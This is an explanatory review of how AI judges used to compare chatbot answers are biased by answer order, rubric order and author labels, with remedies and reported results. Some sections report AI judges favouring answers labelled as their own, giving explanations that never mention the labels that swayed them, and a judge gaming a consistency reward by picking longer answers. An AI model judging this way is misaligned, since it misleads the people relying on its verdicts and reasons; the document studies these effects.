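Balancing the order of answers matters within each judge and each pair, not just overall. In one calculation in *OSCAR*, a judge has a sensitivity of 1 and an order term of 1. If the statistical model omits the order term, the judge's measured sensitivity would be about 0.8 with balanced orders, and 0.53 if the better answer comes first in only 40% of the comparisons. This imbalance could occur even if every AI model appeared in each slot equally often overall. Including the order term gives the correct value of 1 in both cases.

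If a judge always picks the same slot, the best estimate of the order term is infinite, because a larger term always fits the data better. Butler and Whelan describe how to detect such cases before fitting. *OSCAR* adds a small penalty for extreme values, which makes the estimate finite but partly dependent on the penalty.

An order term is easier to justify than a similar correction for length or style, because swapping two answers changes their positions but not their length or style. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every answer has its own quality score, pairwise verdicts contain no information about how much of an answer's success comes from a fixed feature such as length. On 48 sets of real verdicts, a wide range of values for the length effect fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't narrow that range.

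A model that gives each chatbot one score, as OSCAR does, can still estimate a length effect, because the same chatbot writes answers of different lengths. But the estimate may mix a preference for long answers with a real tendency for longer answers to be better. Correcting for a bias that doesn't exist can also make results less accurate. When Xu and colleagues fitted bias terms to a simulated judge that had no bias, they found 79% of the truly best answers, compared with 86% without the terms. They attribute the drop to estimating an effect that should have been zero.

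### When plain averaging is enough

If an organiser has two models and one judge, and only wants to know which model is better, averaging over both orders is usually enough. Cai and colleagues show that, for any pair, an answer's averaged probability of winning is above one half exactly when the judge would prefer it without order bias. Adding an order term wouldn't make the winner any clearer, because it can't recover the information lost to position bias.

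This result applies to a single quality gap, but a set of prompts contains many. Because averaging shrinks small gaps more than large ones, a strongly biased judge can occasionally reverse the overall result. Suppose X is slightly better on 85% of prompts, by a gap of 0.5, and Y is much better on the other 15%, by a gap of 3. An unbiased judge with a sensitivity of 1 would give X 53.6% of the wins. A judge with D = 0.8 would give it 48.8%, even after averaging. Such a reversal requires both a strong bias and a very uneven mix of gaps, so it is unlikely when D is small.

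Averaging is also adequate for many rankings in which a single judge compares several models in balanced order. The averaged verdicts no longer fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, but over a moderate range of quality the effect is close to shrinking every score by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

An order term becomes more important when the size of the lead matters. The biased judge in the example picks X 60% of the time across both orders, but X's lead in quality is the same as that of a model that wins 73% with an unbiased judge. A company that replaces its current model only if a new one wins at least 65% would reach opposite decisions with the two judges. The organiser can either report the averaged rate with the judge's D, or fit an order term and report the corrected rate with its wider margin of error.

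An order term is most useful when an organiser weights or selects several judges by their measured reliability. Each judge then needs its own term, because averaging reduces sensitivity most for the most biased judges. The organiser should also fit an order term if the existing data are unbalanced and it is too late to collect the missing order, provided that the order varied enough to separate its effect from that of quality.

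## Why order affects an AI judge, and how to make the judge less sensitive to it

Order swaps and order terms correct the results of a comparison but don't reduce the judge's bias. Other remedies try to change the judge itself by targeting different sources of bias: the way the model processes text, the letters that label the answers, the wording of the prompt and the examples the judge learned from. Some need access to the model's internal workings or to the probabilities behind its verdicts, which an organiser using a commercial model may not have.

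A remedy for position bias can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. When the judge's verdict on a pair changes with the order, one of its two verdicts already favours the better answer. Suppose this happens on 60 of 200 pairs, and a remedy makes the judge consistent on 20 of those 60, ten correctly and ten wrongly. Its position consistency rises from 70% to 80%, but its accuracy averaged over both orders stays the same.

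### Attention and distance

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token draws information from other tokens through an operation called attention. Nearly all current models use causal attention, which lets a token draw only on the tokens before it. A judge therefore processes the first answer without any information about the second, but can draw on the first when processing the second. Models also encode each token's position, because word order affects meaning. The most popular encoding, rotary position embedding, tends to weaken attention between tokens that are far apart.

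Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, argue that only causal attention and position encoding can cause position bias in the standard architecture, because every other operation gives the same result wherever a passage stands. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and compared normal processing with a version that stopped the documents from attending to each other. Causal attention generally favoured earlier documents, while position encoding favoured later ones. These opposite tendencies may help explain why some judges lean towards the first slot and others towards the second, though they don't predict which way a particular judge will lean.

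The PINE method counters position bias without retraining the model, by changing both attention and position encoding. It lets the two answers attend to each other in both directions but keeps the normal word order within each answer. While the model processes either answer, PINE positions that answer after the other. For each token after both answers, including those in the verdict, PINE measures how strongly the token attends to each answer before any position encoding, and places the answer with the stronger attention closer. These positions depend on the answers' content rather than their order in the prompt.

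Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the output is then the same in either order, as long as the change applies to every attention head in every layer of the model. An organiser can make this change to an open model, but not to a commercial one that only accepts prompts and returns text.

PINE guarantees consistency, so only its accuracy needs testing. The table shows results for six of the nine judges on RewardBench, where each pair has a known better answer. The fourth column is the average of the second and third.

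| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of both orders | One random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 66.3% | 66.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.0% | 76.5% | 77.3% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| Qwen-1.5-4B | 29.5% | 76.6% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 79.6% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 87.2% | 75.7% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 82.9% |
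| Qwen-2.5-72B | 87.2% | 80.5% | 83.9% | 83.4% | 84.5% |

PINE raised accuracy for eight of the nine judges, by 0.6 to 5.1 percentage points, compared with using one random order. Qwen-1.5-72B lost a point, which the researchers suspect is because that model was poorly trained. On the reasoning questions, all nine judges gained, by 0.8 to 11.7 points, and five gained more than eight points.

The random-order baseline makes some of these gains look too large. A random order should score close to the average of the two fixed orders. On the reasoning questions, Llama-3-8B scored 80.3% with the better answer first and 66.0% with it second, an average of about 73%, but only 65.3% in random order. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap. PINE's 73.4% is eight points above the random-order score but almost equal to the fixed-order average. Llama-3-70B benefits more clearly, scoring 87.6% with PINE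 and an average of about 84% without it.

PINE took about twice as long as normal judging, or roughly as long as judging each pair in both orders, although the researchers had not tried to speed it up. On the full benchmark, it was less than a point better than judging in different orders and averaging, for both judges they tested, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-1.5-7B. On the reasoning questions, it was better by more than four points. For most pairwise comparisons, PINE has little advantage over swapping the order, and it gives no count of conflicting verdicts to show which pairs are hard for the judge. It is more useful when a prompt contains many passages. With 20 documents, it took about eight times as long as normal, while putting each document in each place once would take 20 requests.

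An older method also makes the output independent of order, by giving both answers the same positions and blocking attention between them. However, the model then can't take one answer into account when processing the other. With Llama-3-8B, this method scored 61.7% on the full benchmark, five points below PINE.

### Answer labels

Swapping the order of two answers usually swaps their labels too, because the first answer shown is usually labelled "A" and the second "B". A judge that picks the first answer in both orders may prefer the first position, the letter A, or both.

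An organiser can separate the two preferences by also changing the letters independently of the slots. Take two equally good answers, X and Y, and a judge whose log-odds of picking an answer rise by 0.6 if it comes first and by 0.4 if its letter is A, and fall by the same amounts otherwise. Its chance of picking X in each arrangement is:

| X's slot | X's letter | Chance of picking X |
|---|---|---|
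| First | A | 73% |
| First | B | 55% |
| Second | A | 45% |
| Second | B | 27% |

Changing only the first answer's letter lowers its chance of being chosen from 73% to 55%, and moving it to the second slot but keeping its letter lowers the chance to 45%. An ordinary swap changes both the letter and the slot, so it measures only the combined drop from 73% to 27%.

Such a swap still balances both preferences, but a judge that favoured the first slot and, equally strongly, the letter B would look unbiased in an ordinary swap test because the two preferences would cancel out. If the organiser later replaced the letters with other labels, the preference for the first slot could show up in the results.

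Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, correct both preferences by adjusting the probabilities the judge gives to "A" and "B". For a sample of pairs, they record the probability of "A" in three arrangements:

- s₀: X is A and comes first, and Y is B and comes second.
- s₁: the answers exchange places but keep their letters.
- s₂: the answers exchange places and the letters stay where they were, so Y is now A.

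An unbiased judge would give "A" the same probability in the first two arrangements, because the letter belongs to X in both. In the third, the letter belongs to Y, so a probability of 70% should become 30%. CalibraEval looks for a function g that turns the raw probabilities into corrected ones that come as close as possible to meeting both conditions:

g(s₀) = g(s₁)

g(s₀) + g(s₂) = 1

A function that always returned 0.5 would meet both conditions perfectly but be useless, so the method also favours functions that keep s₀ and s₂ apart. It assumes that a higher raw probability should never produce a lower corrected one. It doesn't require data on which answers are better.

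The correction moves the threshold at which the verdict switches between "A" and "B". If a judge gives "A" a probability of 65% when the answers are equally good, the correction should turn 65% into 50%. The verdict then changes only on pairs where the judge's raw probability for "A" is between 50% and 65%. Because the same correction applies to every pair, it can't fix a judge that favours "A" on some kinds of material and "B" on others.

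The next table gives averages over three benchmarks. Kappa measures how well the judge's verdicts agree when slots and letters change, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The "instruction" columns show results for a simpler remedy, a prompt that tells the judge to ignore order, letters and length.

| Judge | Kappa, original | Kappa, instruction | Kappa, CalibraEval | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, CalibraEval |
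|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 72.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 70.0% | 69.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-14B | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 69.8% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 74.7% | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen-72B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 86.2% | 85.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 87.4% | 87.1% | 87.4% |

CalibraEval raised consistency and accuracy for all six judges. The three smallest models gained between 1 and 2.5 points of accuracy, but GPT-4o gained less than 0.1 points. A strong judge with little bias has few verdicts for the method to correct.

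CalibraEval can need fewer requests than judging every pair in both orders. With ChatGPT, a function estimated from 10% of the pairs gave more than 85% of the improvement from using the full set. If those pairs need three requests each and the rest need one, the average is 1.2 requests per pair instead of two. The organiser needs a model that provides its probabilities, and the judge in these tests answered with only a letter and no written reasoning.

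### Telling the judge to ignore order

Telling the judge to ignore order adds almost no expense, but the evidence that it helps is poor. In the table above, the instruction lowered kappa for five of the six judges and raised it by less than 0.01 for the sixth. Accuracy fell for five judges and rose by 0.1 points for Llama-3-8B. The instruction also covered length and letters, so these results don't show the effect of the order part alone.

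Other results also suggest that such instructions do little. Wang and colleagues found strong position bias in ChatGPT even though their prompt already contained one. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested a similar instruction on judges that score one answer at a time and tend to favour scores listed in certain positions. The instruction reduced that preference by only 1%.

### Explaining before the verdict

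The original prompt had ChatGPT and GPT-4 score both responses and then explain the scores. A language model writes one token at a time, so an explanation that comes after the scores can't have influenced them. Wang and colleagues therefore asked for the explanation before the scores.

This raised GPT-4's agreement with the human majority from 52.7% to 56.5%, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 52.6%. On 80 questions, that is about three more matching verdicts for GPT-4 and six or seven more for ChatGPT. Averaging three such evaluations raised agreement further, to 58.7% for GPT-4 and 53.2% for ChatGPT.

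ChatGPT's conflicts also fell, from 82.5% of pairs to 35%, but that drop reflects both evidence-first prompting and averaging three evaluations. The original scoring format also seems to have been unusually sensitive to order. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to name the better answer instead of scoring both, it gave conflicting verdicts on 50% of pairs with the ordinary prompt and 42.5% with three evidence-first evaluations. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 54.8%.

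Later results are more mixed. Wang, Zhang and Choi (*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, 2025) compared judges that wrote a brief explanation before the verdict with judges that gave only the verdict. They read the judge's probability for each answer, averaged it over both orders and measured how much it shifted when they swapped the order. In each cell below, the first figure is with an explanation and the second is without one.

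| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy | Average shift | Average squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 88.6% / 90.5% | 0.086 / 0.087 | 0.083 / 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 87.3% / 85.9% | 0.108 / 0.132 | 0.100 / 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 74.2% / 68.6% | 0.357 / 0.329 | 0.193 / 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 80.0% / 76.5% | 0.312 / 0.355 | 0.174 / 0.172 |

Explanations made Llama-3.1-8B more accurate on both benchmarks. They made GPT-4o less accurate on RewardBench and slightly more accurate on MT-Bench. The average shift rose in some cases and fell in others, but the squared shift, which gives more weight to large changes, was always higher with an explanation.

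A shift of 1, from certainty about one answer to certainty about the other, is still 1 when squared, while a shift of 0.5 becomes 0.25. For GPT-4o on RewardBench with explanations, the average shift and the average squared shift were nearly equal, so almost all of the shift came from complete reversals, on roughly 8% of pairs. Without explanations, the average shift was the same but came from smaller changes spread over more pairs.

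When a judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning probably follows one line of argument and leaves the verdict nearly certain. If the judge reaches opposite verdicts in the two orders, averaging their probabilities then gives almost a tie.

Wang, Zhang and Choi recommend that large judges such as GPT-4o compare answers without an explanation. This advice requires access to the probabilities. It is also based on one prompt design with brief explanations, not on recent models that reason at length before they reply. Long reasoning doesn't reliably remove position bias either, since GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting had the highest rate of changed winners in Mazur's story benchmark.

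Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o was less sensitive to order, but also less accurate, when it compared every pair of answers in writing before ranking them than when it wrote the ranking directly. On RM-Bench, which has six answers to each prompt, the correlation between an answer's position in the judge's prompt and the judge's preference was 0.105 for the direct rankings and 0.079 for the pairwise comparisons. The direct rankings were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 62% for the pairwise comparisons.

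### Swapped copies in training

Developers can train a judge on each example with the answers in both orders. Zhu and colleagues did this with JudgeLM, a family of judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts. For each training example, they added a copy that swapped the two answers and their GPT-4 scores. The copies teach the judge to base its verdict on the answers rather than their order.

The table compares this method with other changes to the same basic judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3,500 examples. The last two columns show which slot gained when a verdict changed after the swap.

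| Training | Agreement with GPT-4 | Position consistency | Changes favouring first slot | Changes favouring second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic judge | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| Swapped copies added | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| Explanation before scores | 75.5% | 74.4% | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 examples | 78.9% | 78.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% |
| 33 billion parameters | 85.4% | 85.2% | 9.3% | 5.5% |

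Swapped copies raised consistency by 5.4 points but agreement with GPT-4 by only 0.6. Asking for an explanation before the scores cut the judge's net lean towards the first slot from 13.1 points to 4.5. But almost as many verdicts still changed when the order was swapped, and more of those changes favoured the second slot.

Using 10,000 examples instead of 3,500 improved consistency almost as much as swapped copies did, and raised agreement by three points. Using a larger model improved both far more. Swapped copies are cheaper than extra examples because they need no new verdicts. Zhu and colleagues paid about $4,000 for 100,000 verdicts from GPT-4, or four cents each, so 6,500 extra examples would cost about $260.

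GPT-4, the teacher, was itself sensitive to order and gave consistent verdicts on only 85.8% of these pairs. If GPT-4 preferred an answer because that answer came first, the swapped copy trains the new judge to prefer it in the second slot too. The new judge may then repeat the mistake in both orders. A developer can reduce this risk by having the teacher judge each pair in both orders and leaving out pairs where its verdicts conflict, though this requires twice as many verdicts.

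The full 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM reached a consistency of 91.4%, higher than its teacher's. On a separate set of pairs with human verdicts, it agreed with people on 75.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. It had far more training data than the basic judge and also learned to use reference answers, so these results can't be attributed to the swapped copies alone.

### Rewarding consistent verdicts

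Researchers are still developing ways to reduce position bias through training, and Cai and colleagues cite two such methods from 2026. A developer could, for instance, use reinforcement learning, which rewards the judge for good verdicts it produces during training. The reward can depend on the judge's verdicts in both orders.

If a judge is rewarded during training whenever it picks the same answer in both orders, it can get the full reward by always choosing the longer answer. It is safer to reward the judge only when it picks the correct answer in both orders, but the developer then needs pairs where the better answer is known.

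Rewarding the judge only when its verdicts in both orders are correct removes the benefit of choosing by slot. A judge that always picks the first slot is right in exactly one order on every pair, so it would earn half of the possible reward if each verdict counted separately, but it earns nothing under this rule. However, the rule gives zero whether the two verdicts conflict or are both wrong, so it doesn't penalise the judge for turning a conflict into a consistent mistake. The developer still has to measure accuracy and consistency separately on pairs the judge has not seen in training.

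### Scoring each answer alone

The most direct way to remove the effect of order is to show the judge one answer at a time and compare the scores. The answers then can't influence each other, but the judge also loses the chance to compare their details.

Whether accuracy rises depends on the judge. With the better of the two prompts in each case, with or without an explanation, Wang, Zhang and Choi obtained these results:

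| Judge and benchmark | Scoring each answer alone | Choosing between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 81.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4o was more accurate when it saw both answers together, while Llama-3.1-8B did better with one at a time. The researchers suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to benefit from the extra context.

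Scoring each answer separately also produces many ties. When scoring from 1 to 9 without explanations, GPT-4o gave both answers the same most likely score on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 35%. An organiser with access to the probability the judge assigns to each score can break most of these ties by using the average score. For example, if the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to 8, the average is 7.4. On the tied pairs, the average favoured the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. Overall accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

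### Order inside the marking scheme

Scoring one answer at a time removes the order of the answers, but order can still affect the judge. The prompt often contains a rubric, which lists the possible scores and describes each one, and the judge may favour scores in certain places on that list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measured this with six open models. For a five-point rubric, it used ten orders in which each score appeared twice in each place, so a judge with no preference for any place would choose each one about 20% of the time.

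On SummEval, a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position close to 20% of the time.

Averaging over the ten orders balances this preference, but it doesn't always bring the scores closer to human ones. Compared with ten readings in the usual order, averaging over different orders raised the correlation with human scores by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval and by 0.070 for Gemma-3-27B on HANNA, a set of stories. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gain was about 0.02 on each set. Balancing mainly helps strongly biased judges, but not all of them. On HANNA, Gemma-3-12B clearly preferred certain positions, yet its correlation didn't improve.

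Changes to the prompt helped less reliably. Asking the judge to check the answer step by step reduced position bias by 8%, but writing the rubric as prose instead of a list increased it by 21%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it the most, by 34%, but none of the prompts eliminated it.

The order of the rubric can change which answer wins even when it has little effect on the correlation with human scores. When the judges scored four answers to the same prompt, switching from the usual order to balanced orders changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still changed its top answer on at least 21%. Some of these changes may come from ties. A judge that reads the same order repeatedly tends to give the same whole number each time, so averaging over different orders can separate answers that had tied.

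When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the score for a criterion such as coherence can also depend on whether it comes first or last. This effect was statistically clear in 58 of 60 tests and moved one average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Balancing the order of the criteria clearly improved agreement with people in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. An organiser can shuffle the criteria or ask about each one in a separate request. Separate requests remove the effect but multiply the number of requests needed.

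## How showing a model's name changes the verdict

Swapping the order of the two responses does not remove any bias for or against a model's name. To measure this bias, researchers change only a response's stated author and see how much the verdict shifts.

Suppose a judge compares the answers of models X and Y to 200 prompts, in balanced order. Without names, it picks X on 110 prompts, or 55%. With the true names it picks X on 124, or 62%, and with the names exchanged it picks X on 94, or 47%. A comparison that showed the true names would therefore overstate X's win rate by seven points. The gap between true and exchanged names is 15 points, because exchanging them takes the better name away from X and also gives it to Y. Published figures often describe this larger gap.

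*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) used a stricter control, in which judges compared two summaries from the same language model, one labelled "LLM" and the other "TradML". The labels therefore gave no real information about quality. With an ordinary prompt, adding them moved between 29% and 51% of the judges' probability towards the summary that the label favoured, and almost none the other way.

### Three effects of a name

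A name such as "Claude" can influence an AI judge in three ways. The judge may have picked up Claude's reputation from its training data. If the judge is itself Claude, it may treat the answer as its own. The name also reveals that an AI wrote the answer.

| Effect | Labels that isolate it | When it can distort a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Names of two models, neither of them the judge | The judge recognises at least one name |
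| Belief that the answer is its own | "Your own" and "another language model" | The judge is one of the contestants |
| Human or machine authorship | "Written by a human" and "written by an AI" | One of the answers comes from a person |

It is sometimes reasonable for a judge to use a model's name. If the model has usually been right, its name is evidence about an answer that the judge can't fully check. But a comparison is meant to measure how good the answers are, and a verdict that relies on reputation partly repeats earlier rankings. A new model would have to write better answers than a famous one to win equally often.

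### Real model names

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' names affect how their writing is judged. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten blog posts of about 200 words, using the same ten titles. The models then judged all 30 posts without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. They chose the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

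The table shows how often each judge chose its own post as the best.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 44.7% | 25.8% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% as "Claude" |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60% | 54.2% as "ChatGPT", 18.5% as "Gemini" |

Gemini chose its own posts 11% of the time when they were labelled "Gemini" and 51% of the time when the same posts were labelled "Claude". In general, the "Claude" label raised a post's share of the votes and the "Gemini" label lowered it. The largest swing in votes was 50 percentage points, but ratings never moved by more than 12 points on a 100-point scale. Votes moved more partly because a small change in how a judge rates two similar posts can reverse its choice of the best one. Names can therefore distort a pairwise comparison more than the ratings suggest.

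Several of these figures don't fit the paper's interpretation. Saraf and colleagues write that, under one set of false labels, the judges consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own. But under those labels, Gemini gave 51% of its votes to posts labelled "Claude", and Claude gave 54% to posts labelled "ChatGPT", which left at most 46% for posts labelled "Claude". Reputation explains Gemini's choice better than self-preference does. Claude's choice is harder to attribute to any label, because the posts labelled "ChatGPT" were Claude's own and it may have preferred their style or content. The ratings support the paper's claim better, since informativeness scores rose by eight to ten points when a post falsely carried the judge's name.

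The experiment is also small. Each judge chose among posts on only ten titles, and repeating the votes would not add new material. The experiment is good evidence that names can change a judge's choice, but the size of the effect and which names benefit may differ for current models.

Judges also seem to disagree about which models are good. In a small code-review experiment, three open models decided whether to merge a piece of Python code at once or test it first. Only the name of the AI system that had submitted the code changed. When no name was shown, Qwen3.6-27B gave merging an average probability of about one in eight. Naming Claude Opus 4.6 raised that probability by 19 percentage points, but invented names raised it by eight points, so only about 11 of the 19 points can come from anything Qwen associated with Claude.

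Qwen trusted names from its own family less than other familiar model names. Every name made another judge, gpt-oss-120b, more cautious. The effect was smallest for the names of OpenAI, its developer, and largest for "an external assistant", a label with no reputation. The effect of Claude's name on Qwen fell to eight points when the instructions were in Chinese and three when they were in Polish. These judges reviewed one piece of code at a time with their reasoning mode off, so the figures do not convert directly into win rates. But they show why a test of reputation should include an invented name as well as no name.

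### "Your own" and "another language model"

Showing real names can't separate the effect of a model's reputation from the effect of telling a judge that an answer is its own. Chae and colleagues therefore used the labels "your own selection" and "another language model" instead of names in their story-ingredient task. Every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, so the task also removed differences in the models' writing styles.

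A simple classifier could still match 51% of selections to the right model out of ten, compared with 10% by chance. Before any labels appeared, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than those of other models. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points on the seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. Once Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and severity and left out the two undiscriminating judges, self-preference averaged only 0.003 points.

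In the labelled test, each judge received 40 pairs of selections matched by quality. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one from another model, and the average scores the judge had given them without labels differed by no more than 0.25 points. The judge then scored every selection under both labels, three times each.

| Who really made the selection | Score as "your own selection" | Score as "another language model" |
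|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The scores varied with the label (columns) but hardly at all with the true author (rows). All ten judges gave higher scores under "your own selection". Compared with their scores without labels, six judges both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of selections labelled as a rival's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered those of selections labelled as a rival's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the scores under the rival label more.

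Because the judges scored one selection at a time, this experiment doesn't show how many pairwise verdicts the labels would reverse. But the average effect of 0.43 points is larger than the largest difference allowed within a matched pair, which suggests the labels could decide close comparisons.

The effect was smaller and less consistent when Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in the same style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. It had no clear effect on the score for expected effectiveness.

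A false identity can have a similar effect. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told each model that it was a different one and asked it to rate job candidates who preferred one AI model or another. The models tended to favour candidates who preferred the model named in the false identity, though by less than 0.2 points in the comparisons of GPT with Claude and Gemini.

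Showing a judge's real name may have a different effect from using the words "your own". Ansari and colleagues found slightly less self-preference when medical judges could see the names. One possible reason is that a model may not recognise its own product name, especially if the name is newer than its training data.

### Human and machine authors

Labelling a text as written by a person or by an AI can also change a judge's verdict considerably. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages, in English translation, from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles. People and AI judges then chose which of the two texts matched the style better, with the texts shown in random order.

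Some judges saw no author names, some saw the correct names, and others saw the names swapped, so that GPT-4's text was labelled as Queneau's. In a second study, 14 AI models judged texts written by the same 14 models, again paired with Queneau's. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI text.

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
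| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 AI models, texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

Exchanging the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the 13 AI models' choices by 34.3. Each model shifted more than people did on average. The relevant change for an ordinary comparison is from no labels to true labels, which shifted people's choices by 7.5 percentage points and the AI judges' by 19.6. On Arena's chess-style scale, the AI judges' shift would lower the AI author's rating by about 145 points.

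The AI judges showed a similar bias when the labels were only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and even when the AI was described as "award-winning" and the person had no description. They therefore seem to have favoured mainly human authorship, though Queneau's fame could have caused some of the bias in the original test, where the labels gave his name.

This effect should largely cancel out when both answers have AI models' names on them. It matters when a benchmark includes human work, as DevBench does, or when a company compares a chatbot's replies with its staff's. If the organiser of such a test tells the judge who wrote each answer, the organiser could conclude that people do better even if the judge would have preferred the AI's answers without labels.

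Other labels can make AI judges disagree with one another. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* describes a study by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale in which four models made 192,000 assessments of statements on controversial topics. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time when no source was given, but substantially less when the researchers added false sources. All four agreed much less with a statement when it was attributed to a person from China, and most agreed slightly less when it was attributed to another AI. The study measured whether the models agreed with a statement, not how highly they rated its writing.

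### What the judges' explanations leave out

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a judge's reasons can reveal the influence of a name. Six AI judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. After each pair, the prompt stated who had supposedly written each item, and the researchers then swapped these statements.

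On the creative texts, all six judges favoured texts labelled as human-written over those labelled as model-written. Swapping the labels changed how often a judge chose the first text by 7 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 for GPT-4o and 45 for Gemma-3-27B. On the factual questions, the shift was 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen3-235B and Llama3-70B. With 100 pairs, that is six or seven verdicts, so each small shift is uncertain on its own. All these shifts are net, so more verdicts may have changed if some moved in the opposite direction.

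The judges mentioned the stated author in no more than 2% of their explanations. When the label instead gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen mentioned it in 46% of its explanations for the factual answers, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. When the label described the author of a creative text as educated or uneducated, Qwen's choices shifted by 74 points, but it mentioned the label in only 13% of its explanations. A judge's explanations therefore don't reliably show which labels affected its verdict.

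The explanations instead contain a plausible argument about the text. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same AI judge discussed the same two texts, once with true labels and once with swapped ones. The judge changed its choice in 32.5% of these pairs. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because the judges were not perfectly consistent when they repeated a comparison. When a judge discussed in both explanations whether the texts followed the rules of the style, the two arguments supported different texts in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity.

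Labels swayed the AI judges even in a style whose rule, a ban on the letter "e", can be checked by counting letters. Queneau's translator obeyed the rule, but GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. AI judges chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time with the true labels and 64% of the time when they thought a person had written it. Some praised it for leaving the letter out. The share of people choosing GPT-4's version fell from 39% to 18% with the same change of label, though only about 30 people judged this style under each set of labels.

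### Small averages and larger effects on single texts

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested newer judges with a less obvious label, the filename. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon gave scores from 0 to 10 to four texts that Popov had written himself. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Claude.md" or "Document_from_Sergey.md". Each judge scored every combination of text and filename 152 times. A second study used 90 texts written by AI models from the same three developers, with 12 scores for each combination.

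The table gives average differences in points. The first column compares AI names with either "Sergey" or no name, and the second compares AI names with people's names. The last two columns cover only how the judge treats texts from its own developer's model.

| Judge | AI name, human-written texts | AI name, AI-written texts | Own name against rivals' names | Self-preference without a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
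| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.11 | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | −0.13 | +0.16 | +0.55 |

Filenames had small effects on average, and only Gemini gave its own texts a sizeable bonus when the filename included its developer's name. GPT and Gemini preferred their own texts much more strongly when the filename gave no author. Their self-preference came more from the text itself than from the name.

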